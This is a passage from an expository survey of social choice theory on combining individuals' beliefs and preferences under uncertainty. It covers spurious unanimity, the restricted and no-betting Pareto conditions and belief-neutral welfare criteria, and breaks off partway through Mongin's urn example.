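Suppose two men are considering a duel, and each is 90 per cent confident of winning. Each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 0.83, so both agree to the duel. One of them wins and the other loses, so under any single probability distribution their chances of winning add up to one and cannot both be above 5/6. They agree to fight only because their beliefs contradict each other.

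| Probability that the first gentleman wins | The first expects | The second expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| each uses his own belief (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9, the first gentleman's belief | 0.4 | −4.4 | −4 |
| 0.5, the average | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 0.1, the second gentleman's belief | −4.4 | 0.4 | −4 |

The sum is −4 under every shared belief because one man gains 1 and the other loses 5 whoever wins.

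The table shows that neither gentleman's belief supports the duel when the observer applies it to both men. This helps to answer an objection to Mongin's argument, which is that the observer need not know whose reasons are right because both men's reasons favour the duel, even though they contradict each other. The sum in the first row is positive only because the observer evaluates each man's utility with that man's own belief. An observer with a single prior could still favour the duel if it adopted one gentleman's belief and also gave his utility enough extra weight. If it adopted the first gentleman's belief, it would have to weigh his utility more than eleven times as heavily as the other's.

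Gilboa and colleagues argue only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel. They do not argue against the duel itself. The sum of −4 is a reason against it, but that sum depends on giving the two men equal weight, and their agreement provides no basis for choosing weights.

### Genuine and spurious cases in the proof

According to Mongin, most writers respond to the impossibility theorem by dropping the Pareto condition and keeping the requirement that the merged agent satisfy the same axioms as the parties. They need an argument for that requirement, since what is rational for a person may not be right for an agent that represents several people. The argument from spurious unanimity also leads to dropping the Pareto condition, but without assuming that the merged agent maximises expected utility. It relies instead on disputable claims about reasons, so Mongin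 admits that it is less sharp than a theorem.

Mongin observes that the theorem's technical conditions ensure that the Pareto condition applies to at least one case each of genuine and spurious unanimity. The impossibility comes from applying the Pareto condition to both in succession.

In the split case, A and B both prefer a quarter each to nothing. Suppose they choose between getting a quarter each if E occurs and getting a quarter each if a roulette wheel with agreed odds comes up red. Both prefer to rely on E if the chance of red is below 0.2, and on the wheel if it is above 0.8. In these cases they agree about which outcome is better and which event is likelier, so their unanimity is genuine. A merged agent that respects it must prefer a quarter each to nothing and give E a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. This leaves room for many compromises, such as a prior of 0.5 with equal weights.

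If the Pareto condition applies to the bet and its reverse, where the unanimity is spurious, a prior of 0.5 no longer works and neither do equal weights, because the merged agent has to lean towards the same party in both its prior and its weights. As the previous section showed, bets with other stakes exclude the remaining compromises, so the merged agent can only copy A or B.

This suggests applying the Pareto condition only to the genuine cases. Mongin tentatively proposes that, under uncertainty, a unanimous preference binds the observer if and only if the parties agree on both the probability ranking and the utility ranking that underlie it. The impossibility proof fails under this principle, and Mongin reports that a non-dictatorial merged agent then exists. In the split case, an agent with equal weights and a prior of 0.5 can follow A and B in the choices between E and the wheel and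 still reject the bet.

Mongin nevertheless found his principle unconvincing. If the merged agent maximises expected utility, the principle also commits it to every probability ranking that the parties share, and he gave an urn example in which the agent should reject such a ranking.

### What counts as a reason

Telling genuine from spurious unanimity requires knowing when two parties have the same reason for a preference. Mongin relies on expected utility theory, in which the only reasons for preferring an act are the probabilities of events and the utilities of outcomes. He allows that the parties might share a reason under some other account of reasons. For instance, A and B could both say that they prefer the bet because it will probably give them what they want.

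Even within expected utility theory, the answer depends on how finely one describes the events. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines two investors who would share the profits of a project equally. The project succeeds only if two independent events both occur, and then it returns ten times the outlay, so the investors should go ahead if the probability of success is above 0.1.

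| | First event | Second event | Success | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | don't invest |
| Investor 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | don't invest |
| Averages for each event | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | invest |

Under Mongin's tentative principle, the investors' agreement is genuine because they want the same thing and give success the same probability. But each considers likely what the other considers unlikely, so their reasons conflict by the standard of Mongin's general argument. A group that combined their views on each event separately would invest, although neither investor would.

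Combining the investors' probabilities by their geometric mean avoids the problem in this example. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, which again gives the project a 0.09 chance of success. Nehring shows that this solution does not generalise. He constructs decisions involving six independent events for which no rule can always respect the parties' unanimous verdict if it treats them alike and combines their probabilities event by event. The investors share one utility function, so the conflict here comes from their beliefs alone.

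Mongin suspected that spurious unanimity would also arise in other decision theories that treat beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting and cover enough acts, but he did not investigate this. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) supports his suspicion indirectly by extending the impossibility to preferences more general than subjective expected utility.

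Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find spurious unanimity in Truman Bewley's theory, in which an agent has a set of priors. The agent judges one act at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. If each act has the higher expected utility under some prior, the agent withholds judgement.

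In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, while Bob gets −70 in the first state and 30 in the second. Both consider every probability between 0.2 and 0.8 plausible for the first state. Each politician's expected utility from the reform therefore ranges from −50 to 10, so neither can judge the status quo at least as good as the reform. A merged agent that gives Ann and Bob equal weight values the reform at an average of −20 in both states, so it prefers the status quo whatever its priors are. It therefore violates a possible requirement that the merged agent withhold that judgement whenever all the parties do.

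Kurata and Nakamura conclude that Ann and Bob's unanimity is spurious even though they have the same set of priors. Ann withholds judgement because the probability of the first state may be 0.8, and Bob because it may be 0.2. In Bewley's theory, then, people with identical beliefs can agree for different reasons. The ordinary Pareto condition does not cover this case because it applies only when the parties rank the two acts.

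### Agreement without uncertainty

Mongin also applies his argument to choices whose consequences everyone knows. In a second version of the bridge example, the bridge is certain both to destroy L's traditional way of life and to make life more convenient for the poor. A group he calls the cynics welcomes the end of the old ways but regrets the convenience, because better-off poor people will demand a say in politics. The sentimentalists welcome the convenience and regret the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin holds that the observer should not endorse the bridge on this basis, because the groups' reasons are again opposed. The observer would have to decide for itself which effects are good.

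Unlike the duellists, each group knows exactly what it will get from the bridge and prefers it to having no bridge. Suppose the cynics value the end of tradition at 3 and the convenience at −1, and the sentimentalists value them at −1 and 3. The bridge is then worth 2 to each group, and every weighted sum with positive weights favours it. In the duel, one man was bound to lose, and no belief the two men could have shared would have made the fight worthwhile for both.

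If this agreement is spurious, so is the agreement behind most ordinary trade. When a baker sells a loaf, the baker prefers the money and the customer prefers the bread. Both favour the sale, but each likes the part of it that the other dislikes. Few people would deny that their agreement gives an observer a reason to approve of the sale.

Mongin could reply that the observer should approve of the sale because it makes both people better off, not because both prefer it. The cynics and the sentimentalists, by contrast, are judging what is good for their country, and neither group need benefit personally. But if this reply works, opposed preferences alone don't give the observer reason to discount an agreement. The money can benefit the baker while the bread benefits the customer, so the observer can accept both reasons at once, but cannot accept both that E has a probability of 0.8 and that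 it has a probability of 0.2. The argument is therefore much stronger against agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs than against agreement that rests only on different tastes.

Mongin's broader version would also undermine Harsanyi's theorem. A and B both prefer a fair toss for the whole unit to receiving 0.24 each. They agree about the coin but rank its outcomes in opposite order. Unless the toss itself counts as an outcome, Mongin's tentative principle therefore does not require the merged agent to share their preference, and it could choose 0.24 each. The derivation of the weighted sum would then fail even for parties with identical priors. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by restricting the Pareto condition according to beliefs alone, so that agreement about the coin still counts.

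### Self-interest and responsibility

Contradictory beliefs may not be enough to determine whether unanimity is spurious either. Nehring argues that how compelling the Pareto condition is depends on how the parties are related to the decision. He assumes that they all know one another's judgements and have nothing left to discuss, since otherwise their agreement might reflect information they have not yet shared.

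Nehring thinks the case for respecting the two investors' agreement is strong if they are risking their own money. Both know about the 0.25 figure and how it arises, yet they still give the project only a 9 per cent chance. Investing anyway would amount to telling them that they should not believe what they do. He gives two defences of the Pareto condition against this kind of paternalism. The pluralist defence is that rational people with the same information can have different priors, so their disagreement is not evidence of a mistake. The liberal defence is that even if someone has made a mistake, people have a right to make their own mistakes in matters of self-interest.

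Suppose the investors are trustees who manage a fund for an under-age heir. They have no legitimate stake in the outcome, so their preferences don't count, and their judgements matter only as information about what would be good for the heir. The liberal defence fails because trustees have no right to make mistakes at the heir's expense. Nehring thinks the pluralist defence fails as well. The group's belief is now 0.25, and accepting that figure does not require either trustee to give up 0.09. Since the two events are independent, the trustees' opinions about each event contain everything relevant to the project. Their shared verdict adds only the fact that each doubts a different event, and Nehring sees no reason for that to count against investing.

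Strangely, this implies that a sole trustee who knew the other investor's opinion could responsibly act on his own estimate of 0.09 and decline, but that the two together should invest on the same information. Nehring accepts this and suggests that a group with a shared responsibility is an agent distinct from its members. One could equally take it as a sign that the figure of 0.25 is wrong.

A decision-maker may also distrust a unanimous panel of experts. In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), the experts all value an uncertain option at 100, but their beliefs diverge so much that the decision-maker doubts the consensus and chooses a safe option instead. Respecting unanimity is more plausible if she is confident in the panel. Her doubts concern the experts' competence, and would be inappropriate if the experts were choosing for themselves.

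Nehring's investors have identical interests, unlike the gentlemen in the duel or A and B, but his two defences don't depend on that. If A and B own the unit and want to bet it on E, a merged agent that refuses is overriding both of them about their own property. Mongin's international organisation, by contrast, is spending its own money and has to justify the bridge to others. A merged agent resembles a broker for A and B if it only carries out their wishes, and resembles the organisation if it has to answer for the result. The parties' consent may be reason enough for a broker to act, but Mongin's second requirement excludes that possibility from the start.

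## Counting only agreement that does not rest on conflicting beliefs

If an agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs gives the merged agent no reason to act, one remedy is to apply the Pareto condition only where the parties' beliefs do not conflict. Gilboa and colleagues proposed such a condition in 2004 and proved that a merged agent can satisfy it with a single prior and without a dictator. They wanted a positive result partly because, if nobody could combine the preferences of all citizens, a party that won power through an accidental majority might feel free to ignore everyone else.

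### The restricted Pareto condition

Call an event agreed if all the parties give it the same probability. Call an act agreed if the parties give the same probability to every set of outcomes that it could produce. The restricted Pareto condition covers only agreed acts:

If f and g are agreed acts and f ∼ᵢ g for every party i, then f ∼₀ g.

In the split case, giving A and B half the unit each and tossing a fair coin for all of it are both agreed acts. The bet on E is not, because A and B disagree about the odds of E. The merged agent may therefore reject the bet, and it may reject the duel for the same reason.

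The definition does not involve the merged agent's beliefs, so an event counts as agreed even if the merged agent gives it a different probability from the one the parties share.

The theorem assumes that everyone, including the merged agent, maximises subjective expected utility. It also assumes that the priors are atomless, which means that any event with positive probability divides into parts that are less likely. Under these assumptions, the restricted Pareto condition holds if and only if there are weights vᵢ, which sum to one, and weights aᵢ such that

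p₀(E) = Σ vᵢ · pᵢ(E) for every event E

u₀(x) = Σ aᵢ · uᵢ(x) for every outcome x, up to a constant

The weights on beliefs are independent of the weights on utilities. A merged agent can give A's beliefs twice the weight of B's and still count their utilities equally, which Mongin's theorem rules out. If no belief weight is negative, the merged prior is a linear pool (a weighted arithmetic average of the parties' priors).

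The equation for utilities is Harsanyi's conclusion, as expected, since acts whose odds nobody disputes correspond to his lotteries. The equation for beliefs is harder to foresee, and both Brandl (2020) and Gilboa and colleagues call it surprising. The condition covers only acts with undisputed odds, yet it restricts the merged agent's probability for every disputed event.

### The proof

Suppose every party gives an event H a probability of one half, but the merged agent gives it 0.6. Suppose also that the merged agent prefers outcome x to outcome y. One act gives x if H occurs and y if it does not, and a second act swaps the two outcomes. Each party sees an even chance of x under both acts, so each is indifferent between them. Because the parties agree on these chances, the merged agent must be indifferent too. But it prefers the first act, which it thinks has a 0.6 chance of producing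 x. The merged agent must therefore give H a probability of one half, as the parties do.

Now suppose that A and B give another event, F, the same probabilities they give E, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The merged agent must then give E and F the same probability. To see why, suppose it gives E 0.6 and F 0.4. Toss a coin that everyone considers fair and independent of both events, and let G be the event that either the coin lands heads and E occurs, or it lands tails and F does not.

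| Event | A's probability | B's probability | Merged agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| not-F | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A and B both assign G a probability of 0.5, so the merged agent must too, but its probabilities for E and F imply 0.6.

The general proof uses Lyapunov's convexity theorem instead of assuming a coin. Each event has a list of probabilities, one from the merged agent and one from each party. If the priors are atomless, the theorem implies that any weighted average of two events' lists is itself the list of some event. An event with G's probabilities therefore exists even without a coin.

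The merged agent's probability for an event therefore depends only on the parties' probabilities for that event. By Lyapunov's theorem again, if each party's probability for an event is the average of its probabilities for two other events, the same is true of the merged agent. This makes the merged agent's probability a linear function of the parties' probabilities, plus a constant. The constant is zero because everyone gives the impossible event a probability of zero, which establishes the equation for beliefs. The weights sum to one because everyone gives the certain event a probability of one.

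Lyapunov's theorem also provides a substitute for the roulette wheel. Given any probabilities that sum to one, the states can be divided into events to which every party assigns those probabilities. The merged agent assigns them too, since its belief weights sum to one. Acts that depend only on these events are equivalent to Harsanyi's lotteries, so his theorem applies to them and yields the equation for utilities.

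The converse is easier to prove. If the merged agent's prior and utility have the required form, the merged agent assigns every agreed event the same probability as the parties do. Its expected utility for an agreed act is then a weighted sum of theirs, so if they are all indifferent between two agreed acts, the merged agent is too.

With two parties, a single number determines the whole merged prior. If the merged agent gives E a probability of 0.6, A's beliefs must have a weight of 2/3 and B's a weight of 1/3. The merged agent must then give a probability of 0.4 to any event that A rates at 0.5 and B at 0.2.

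### Deferring to agreed probabilities

The argument about H worked because the condition applied even though the merged agent disagreed with the parties about H. In *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) weaken the condition so that it covers an act only if the merged agent also shares the parties' probabilities for the relevant events. The merged utility must still be a weighted sum, but the merged prior can now be anything. The argument about H fails at its first step, because a merged agent that assigns H probability 0.6 no longer has to share the parties' indifference.

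The restricted Pareto condition therefore requires the merged agent to respect the parties' tastes and to defer to them about any probability on which they agree. Deferring can be unwise, because the parties may agree on a probability only by accident, when each lacks evidence that another has.

The theorem also permits some odd merged agents. A dictator satisfies the condition, with a weight of one on its own beliefs and utility and zero on everyone else's. Weights can also be negative. Suppose that A and B would agree about everything else if they knew whether E had occurred. Belief weights of 1.2 on A and −0.2 on B then produce a valid prior that gives E a probability of 0.92, although neither A nor B gives it more than 0.8.

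Excluding such cases requires further conditions, which Gilboa and colleagues borrow from Harsanyi and Mongin. Pivato and Tchouante show that the utility weights cannot be negative if the restricted condition covers both preferences and indifference. The condition for the belief weights applies to acts with only two possible outcomes, where everyone, including the merged agent, agrees on which outcome is better. If every party likes one such act at least as much as another, so must the merged agent. For example, A and B would both rather receive a quarter each with a chance of 0.85 on a roulette wheel than if E occurs. An agent that gives E a probability of 0.92 has the opposite preference, so this condition excludes it. The weights can still be zero, so excluding dictators requires an even stricter condition. Brandl's own theorem also determines the utility weights, since it scales each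 party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the results.

The assumption that priors are atomless also matters. If E and not-E were the only states, A and B would assign the same probability only to the certain and impossible events, and the only agreed acts would be constant. No two different divisions leave both A and B indifferent, so the condition would not constrain the merged agent. The merged agent could even rank divisions by the product of the two utilities. Adding a roulette wheel that everyone considers fair and independent of E would make the states finely divisible again.

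### An insurance trade

The restricted Pareto condition does not apply when the parties disagree about the probabilities of an act's outcomes, even if they would both want the act without that disagreement. Suppose A starts with 0.1 of the unit if E occurs and 0.9 if it does not, while B has the rest. Both face a risk, and they can insure each other by agreeing to split the unit equally whether or not E occurs.

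| Probability of E | A, before and after | B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, A's belief | 0.44 and 0.71 | 0.82 and 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 and 0.71 | 0.63 and 0.71 |
| 0.2, B's belief | 0.82 and 0.71 | 0.44 and 0.71 |

Each party expects to gain 0.27 from the trade under its own belief. If both gave E a probability of 0.5, each would still expect to gain 0.08, so their disagreement makes them keener to trade but is not the reason they trade.

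A merged agent that satisfies the restricted condition may still reject this insurance. If it gives A's utility three times the weight of B's and assigns E a probability of 0.25, it values the original holdings at 2.85 and half each at 2.83, so it prefers to leave both parties uninsured.

A condition can also cover some acts whose odds the agents disagree about. In *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, Billot and Qu (2020) propose the belief-proof Pareto condition, which limits unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They prove it equivalent to averaging beliefs and utilities separately, with no negative weights.

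Suppose, for instance, that the reasonable beliefs are the parties' own beliefs and any mixture of them, and that a shared preference counts only if every party would keep it under all of these beliefs. One half of the equivalence then follows from simple algebra. If every party prefers f to g under each party's beliefs, f also ranks above g under any average of those beliefs combined with any weighted sum of their utilities. The condition applies when A and B choose between a quarter each if E occurs and a quarter each with a 0.1 chance on a roulette wheel, because E is the better option under both beliefs. It does not apply to the insurance trade, because B would expect to lose from the trade if it held A's belief. Kurata and Nakamura relate these averaged beliefs to the common-taste Pareto principle, which applies where the parties agree on tastes and also suits agents with several priors.

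### No-betting Pareto

A country deciding whether to build nuclear power plants needs a complete ranking on everyone's behalf, and the 2004 theorem describes what that ranking could look like. Judging whether a particular exchange is an improvement doesn't require a complete ranking. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such exchanges.

Their motivating example compares two trades. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple at twice a banana and Bob values a banana at twice an apple, so they swap until Alice has both apples and Bob has both bananas. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is 1/3. They bet their dollars, with Ann winning if the price is above $100 and Bill winning if it is not. If "money when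 oil is above $100" and "money when it is not" count as two goods, both pairs have the same utility functions and make the same exchange. But Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil, a problem that does not arise for Alice and Bob because tastes cannot be wrong.

Act f no-betting-Pareto dominates act g if two conditions hold. First, everyone whom the switch from g to f affects must strictly prefer f given their own beliefs. Second, there must be a single prior that, if they all held it, would still lead each of them to strictly prefer f. None of them has to actually hold this prior or anything close to it.

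The bet on E fails the test because A would prefer it to an equal split only if the probability of E were above 0.71, and B only if it were below 0.29. The insurance trade passes because both parties gain under any shared probability between 0.38 and 0.62. A business investment can also pass. Gilboa and colleagues describe a founder, Agnes, who gives her start-up a 0.9 chance of earning $10 million but does not want to risk the $1 million it needs. Barry, who is indifferent to risk, gives it a 0.3 chance and provides the money for half of the profit. Barry gains if the chance of success is above 1/6, and Agnes gains if there is any chance of success, so any shared probability above 1/6 would justify the deal, including Agnes's 0.9 and Barry's 0.3.

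No bet passes this test if the parties' wealth carries no risk before the bet, they care only about their own wealth, and they are not risk-loving. Under a shared prior, each party would accept the bet only if their expected wealth rose, but a bet only transfers wealth between the parties, so expected wealth cannot rise for everyone. The result does not cover two people who bet on a football match when their wealth already varies with the stock market. For such cases, Gilboa and colleagues suggest allowing only shared beliefs that treat the match as independent of the market.

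The test can also be run by checking weights instead of searching for a shared belief. A shared belief under which everyone gains from switching from g to f exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the affected parties, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under f than under g in some state. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a state, an opponent picks a party, and the first player's payoff is that party's gain from the switch in that state. A shared belief under which everyone gains is a way of randomising over states that gives the first player a positive average payoff whichever party the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, one exists exactly when, for every way the opponent can randomise over parties, some state gives the first player a positive average payoff. The opponent's probabilities are the weights in the test. The bet on E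 fails at equal weights, because it lowers total utility from 1.41 to 1 in both states.

Both versions can be applied without knowing what the parties believe, as long as their utilities are known and they are willing to trade. When there is a single good, a bookmaker who sees the parties accept a trade that fails the test can design a further bet that at least two people would take from any riskless starting point, and can charge a fee for arranging it. The insurance trade does not make this possible, because two people with identical beliefs might make the same trade.

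### Which shared beliefs should count

No-betting Pareto allows any shared belief, even one far from what the parties think. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart each have two units and can invest them in a joint project.

| State | Abigail receives | Bart receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. Both want to invest, and each would expect 7/3 units if the three states were equally likely, so the project passes. But both consider state 3 impossible, and no shared belief that excludes it would justify the investment. Gilboa and colleagues defend the result by arguing that when two people hold incompatible beliefs, at least one is wrong, and both may then be wrong, even where they agree.

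This defence makes the test depend on which states the analyst includes. As Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge, a trade that fails the test will pass if someone adds a state that every party considers impossible and in which the trade brings everyone eternal bliss. In the split case, the bet would pass if the analyst added a third state in which it gives both A and B a full unit. If that state had a probability of 0.8, and E and not-E had 0.1 each, the bet would be worth 0.9 to both parties, compared with 0.71 for half each.

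*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) closes this gap by requiring the shared belief to match the parties' probabilities for every event on which they agree. A and B both give the third state probability zero, so the shared belief must too, and the bet fails again. The insurance trade still passes because A and B disagree about the probability of E, so the shared belief can still give it 0.5.

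Qu's own example is a bet between Alice and Bob about what fills a pillow. They agree there is a 0.1 chance that it is valuable goose down, in which case they resell the pillow and each make $30. Alice thinks the filling is probably polyester, and Bob thinks it is probably ordinary feathers. If it is either of these, the loser pays the winner $10 and also pays $90 for the pillow, which they have to cut open to find out.

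| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's gain | Bob's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 0.1 | 0.1 | $30 | $30 |
| Feathers | 0.1 | 0.8 | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 0.8 | 0.1 | $10 | −$100 |

Each expects to gain $1. Both would also gain if goose down had a probability of 0.7, feathers 0.2 and polyester 0.1, so the bet passes the no-betting test. But if goose down keeps its agreed probability of 0.1, their combined expected gain is −$75, so at least one of them must lose and the bet fails Qu's test.

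Qu argues that the usual reason for overriding people is that their beliefs conflict, and that this reason does not apply where they agree. The argument is persuasive if nobody has better information than the parties. In practice, though, applying Qu's test requires knowing what the parties believe, which the no-betting test does not.

A stricter test would allow only mixtures of the parties' actual beliefs, ruling out some shared beliefs that Qu would accept. Gilboa and colleagues give an example with three states, to which Amy gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and Bruce gives 0.3, 0.325 and 0.375. Both want an exchange that gives Amy one more unit of utility in state 1 and one less in state 3, and gives Bruce one more in state 2 and one less in state 1. A shared belief can justify the exchange only if state 2 is likelier than state 1 and state 1 is likelier than state 3. No mixture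 of their beliefs ranks the states in that order, because Amy and Bruce both consider state 3 at least as likely as state 2. But they disagree about the probability of every uncertain event, so Qu's test permits probabilities of 0.325, 0.375 and 0.3, and the exchange passes.

Gabrielle Gayer suggested a stricter rule, which requires every party to gain under every party's beliefs. The insurance trade fails this rule because, under A's beliefs, it lowers B's expected utility from 0.82 to 0.71.

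### The belief-neutral criterion

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) assumes that a planner knows some of the parties' beliefs are distorted but not which ones. The planner therefore ignores what each party expects under its own beliefs. It treats every mixture of the parties' beliefs as reasonable, applies each mixture in turn to everyone, and draws a conclusion only if every mixture supports it.

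The criterion has two forms. With fixed weights on the parties, one act is belief-neutral superior to another if its expected weighted sum of utilities is at least as high under every reasonable belief and strictly higher under at least one. Without fixed weights, an allocation is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ between beliefs. An allocation is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief.

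Their main example is another bet on a pillow, which the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson once made. Stiglitz put the probability that the pillow contained natural down at 0.9, and Wilson put it at 0.1. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain $35. Under any single belief, however, the $100 only changes hands and the two men together lose $50.

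The bet on E fails in both forms. At equal weights, it lowers total utility in both states. Without fixed weights, if the planner adopts A's belief, the bet is worth 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. Giving A 0.64 of the unit for certain is also worth 0.8 to A, but it leaves B with a utility of 0.6. For any other probability p the planner adopts, giving A a share of p² for certain works the same way.

The insurance trade is belief-neutral superior to the original holdings at equal weights, since it raises total utility from 1.26 to 1.41 in both states. But if A and B can trade freely in a competitive market, they will trade past half each until A has 16/17 of the unit if E occurs and 1/17 if it does not, with B holding the rest. Total utility is then 1.21, so by this criterion free trade is worse than no trade. If they had started with shares of 0.05 and 0.95, the original total would have been 1.20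 and free trade would have been a slight improvement. Brunnermeier and colleagues reach the same conclusion for financial markets in general. New securities let people both hedge their risks and speculate, and which effect is larger depends on how the risks compare with the disagreement.

The criterion often yields no ranking. Suppose Wilson had believed the pillow was probably poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow were worth $100 to society. The bet would then have had a positive sum under his belief and a negative sum under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend that the planner not intervene in such cases.

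They also set aside disagreements that come from different priors and focus on mistakes in how people process information. A and B could therefore reject the criterion's premise, since nothing in the split case implies that either has reasoned badly. No-betting Pareto does not need this premise, because it applies to parties who satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

| Condition or test | From half each to the bet on E | From the risky holdings to half each |
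|---|---|---|
| Pareto condition | passes | passes |
| Restricted Pareto | does not apply | does not apply |
| Belief-proof Pareto, with all mixtures reasonable | does not apply | does not apply |
| No-betting Pareto | fails | passes |
| Belief-consistent Pareto | fails | passes |
| Belief-neutral criterion, equal weights | worse under every reasonable belief | better under every reasonable belief |

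### Paternalism

All of these proposals disregard some exchanges that every party wants, so Nehring's liberal objection to overriding people's choices about their own property applies to them.

The usual reply is that these tests only withhold endorsement, as in the duel. This is true of no-betting Pareto. The bet on E does not dominate half each, and half each does not dominate the bet, because A and B both prefer the bet. The test therefore leaves the two unranked and gives no reason to stop A and B from betting.

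The reply is weaker if trades must pass the test to be allowed, because a trade that merely lacks endorsement would then be illegal. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who approves large financial trades only if the parties can produce a single belief under which none of them loses. They consider this most reasonable for pension funds and others who manage other people's money, since these parties cannot claim a right to make their own mistakes. Qu goes further, holding that society should disallow a bet that no consistent shared belief can justify, but he also warns that stricter tests could reduce economic activity.

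This reply does not work for the belief-neutral criterion, which ranks the bet below an even split. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the criterion is paternalistic but call it "collective paternalism", since it does not judge one person's choices in isolation. If a woman puts most of her savings into a single company, for example, the criterion gives no basis for objecting. They also require independent evidence that beliefs are distorted. One example is that people tend to invest in their own employers and lose money by doing so, which rules out both hedging and inside knowledge as explanations.

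Their seat belt example tests this restraint. Suppose every motorist knows that a fraction μ of motorists will have an accident, but each is sure of not being among them. Wearing a belt causes each motorist inconvenience c and prevents damage d in an accident, so nobody wears one voluntarily. Under every reasonable belief, the average loss per motorist is μd without belts and c with them, so a law that makes belts compulsory is belief-neutral superior whenever c is less than μd. Yet each motorist expects the law to bring them only the inconvenience, so the criterion favours a law that every motorist would reject, judging by their own interests and beliefs. It is hard to call this withholding endorsement, although the agreed accident rate does prove that some motorists are wrong.

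Brunnermeier and colleagues justify their treatment of bets with the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. They propose to judge the harm by the beliefs of the person who acts. By A's beliefs, the bet on E lowers B's expected utility from 0.71 to 0.2, a loss far larger than A's expected gain. By B's beliefs, the bet does the same to A. Each is knowingly making a bet that they expect to harm the other. An obvious objection is that the other has consented. One of the three economists also disagrees with calling this an externality. Consent carries less weight when one party believes that the other is consenting only because of a mistake, but most people would still let two informed adults make the bet.

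A regulator can respect that view by leaving A and B alone, but a merged agent that has replaced them must choose how to divide the unit. The restricted Pareto condition does not require it to refuse any bet that both want, but if it has a single prior and gives both parties positive weight, it will still prefer to refuse some. It cannot justify the refusal by claiming to know more about E than A and B do, because its choice does not depend on its prior.

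## Settling the merged agent's beliefs separately from its values

The restricted Pareto condition determines the form of both the merged agent's utility and its prior. Pivato and Tchouante object to deriving both from one axiom. They argue that how likely E is is an epistemic question, while how much A's interests should count against B's is an ethical one. Where opinions come from affects how best to combine them but has no bearing on whose interests matter.

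### The ex post school

Some welfare economists separated the two questions long before. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, cite early work by Ross Starr in 1973 and Peter Hammond in the early 1980s, who thought one had to choose between the ex ante and ex post approaches to social welfare. The ex post school, to which Hammond belongs, keeps the Pareto condition for outcomes and drops it for uncertain acts. The merged agent has its own prior p₀ and ranks acts by

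Σ p₀(s) · W(u(f(s)), v(f(s)))

where W is a function that rises whenever one party's utility rises and the other's does not fall.

Ex post Pareto alone does not make W a weighted sum, since the sum of the two utilities plus their product would also satisfy it. But the school accepts the ex ante condition wherever everyone, including the merged agent, agrees on the probabilities, as with a fair coin. Harsanyi's argument then applies, and W must be a weighted sum. Mongin concludes that the school is really distinguishing between identical and differing probabilities, rather than between before and after the uncertainty is resolved.

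Such an agent still rejects the bet on E in the split case, and the school accepts that this overrides a preference A and B share.

Mongin gives the school qualified support because it rejects the Pareto condition in the cases he considers spurious and does not force the merged agent to believe something merely because the parties do. But it gives no method for choosing p₀ beyond the advice to use all relevant information, so he calls it "rather uninformative". He also disputes some people's claim that the school needs less information because the merged agent can ignore the parties' preferences between acts. Those preferences reveal the parties' probabilities, which may be the best evidence available about the state.

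John Broome, and later Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, raised a different objection, that outcomes are never final. The value of anything an analyst calls an outcome depends on further uncertain events. For example, an analyst might leave E out of the list of states and count as an outcome "A and B hold a contract that pays A the whole unit if E, and B the whole unit if not". A and B each value this outcome at 0.8 and an equal split of the unit at 0.71, so ex post Pareto requires the merged agent to prefer the contract. If the analyst lists E among the states, the same contract is an act, and the merged agent may reject it. Ex post agreement can therefore be as spurious as ex ante agreement.

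Mongin finds this objection powerful. A defender of the school could require analysts to describe outcomes so finely that no disputed probability affects their value. In the example, this would put E back among the states. But nobody can list every future event that affects the value of a house or a company. The defender would also need to know which probabilities the parties dispute, and ex post Pareto would then be another rule that respects unanimity only in cases without conflicting beliefs.

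### When shared beliefs mislead

Mongin uses an urn to show that the merged agent can't always adopt the beliefs that the parties share. If it could, at least part of its prior would be easy to settle. The urn contains many balls, say 10 per cent white and the rest black. A and B each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. The merged agent, which sees neither ball, then privately asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). Everyone knows the procedure and the contents of the urn.

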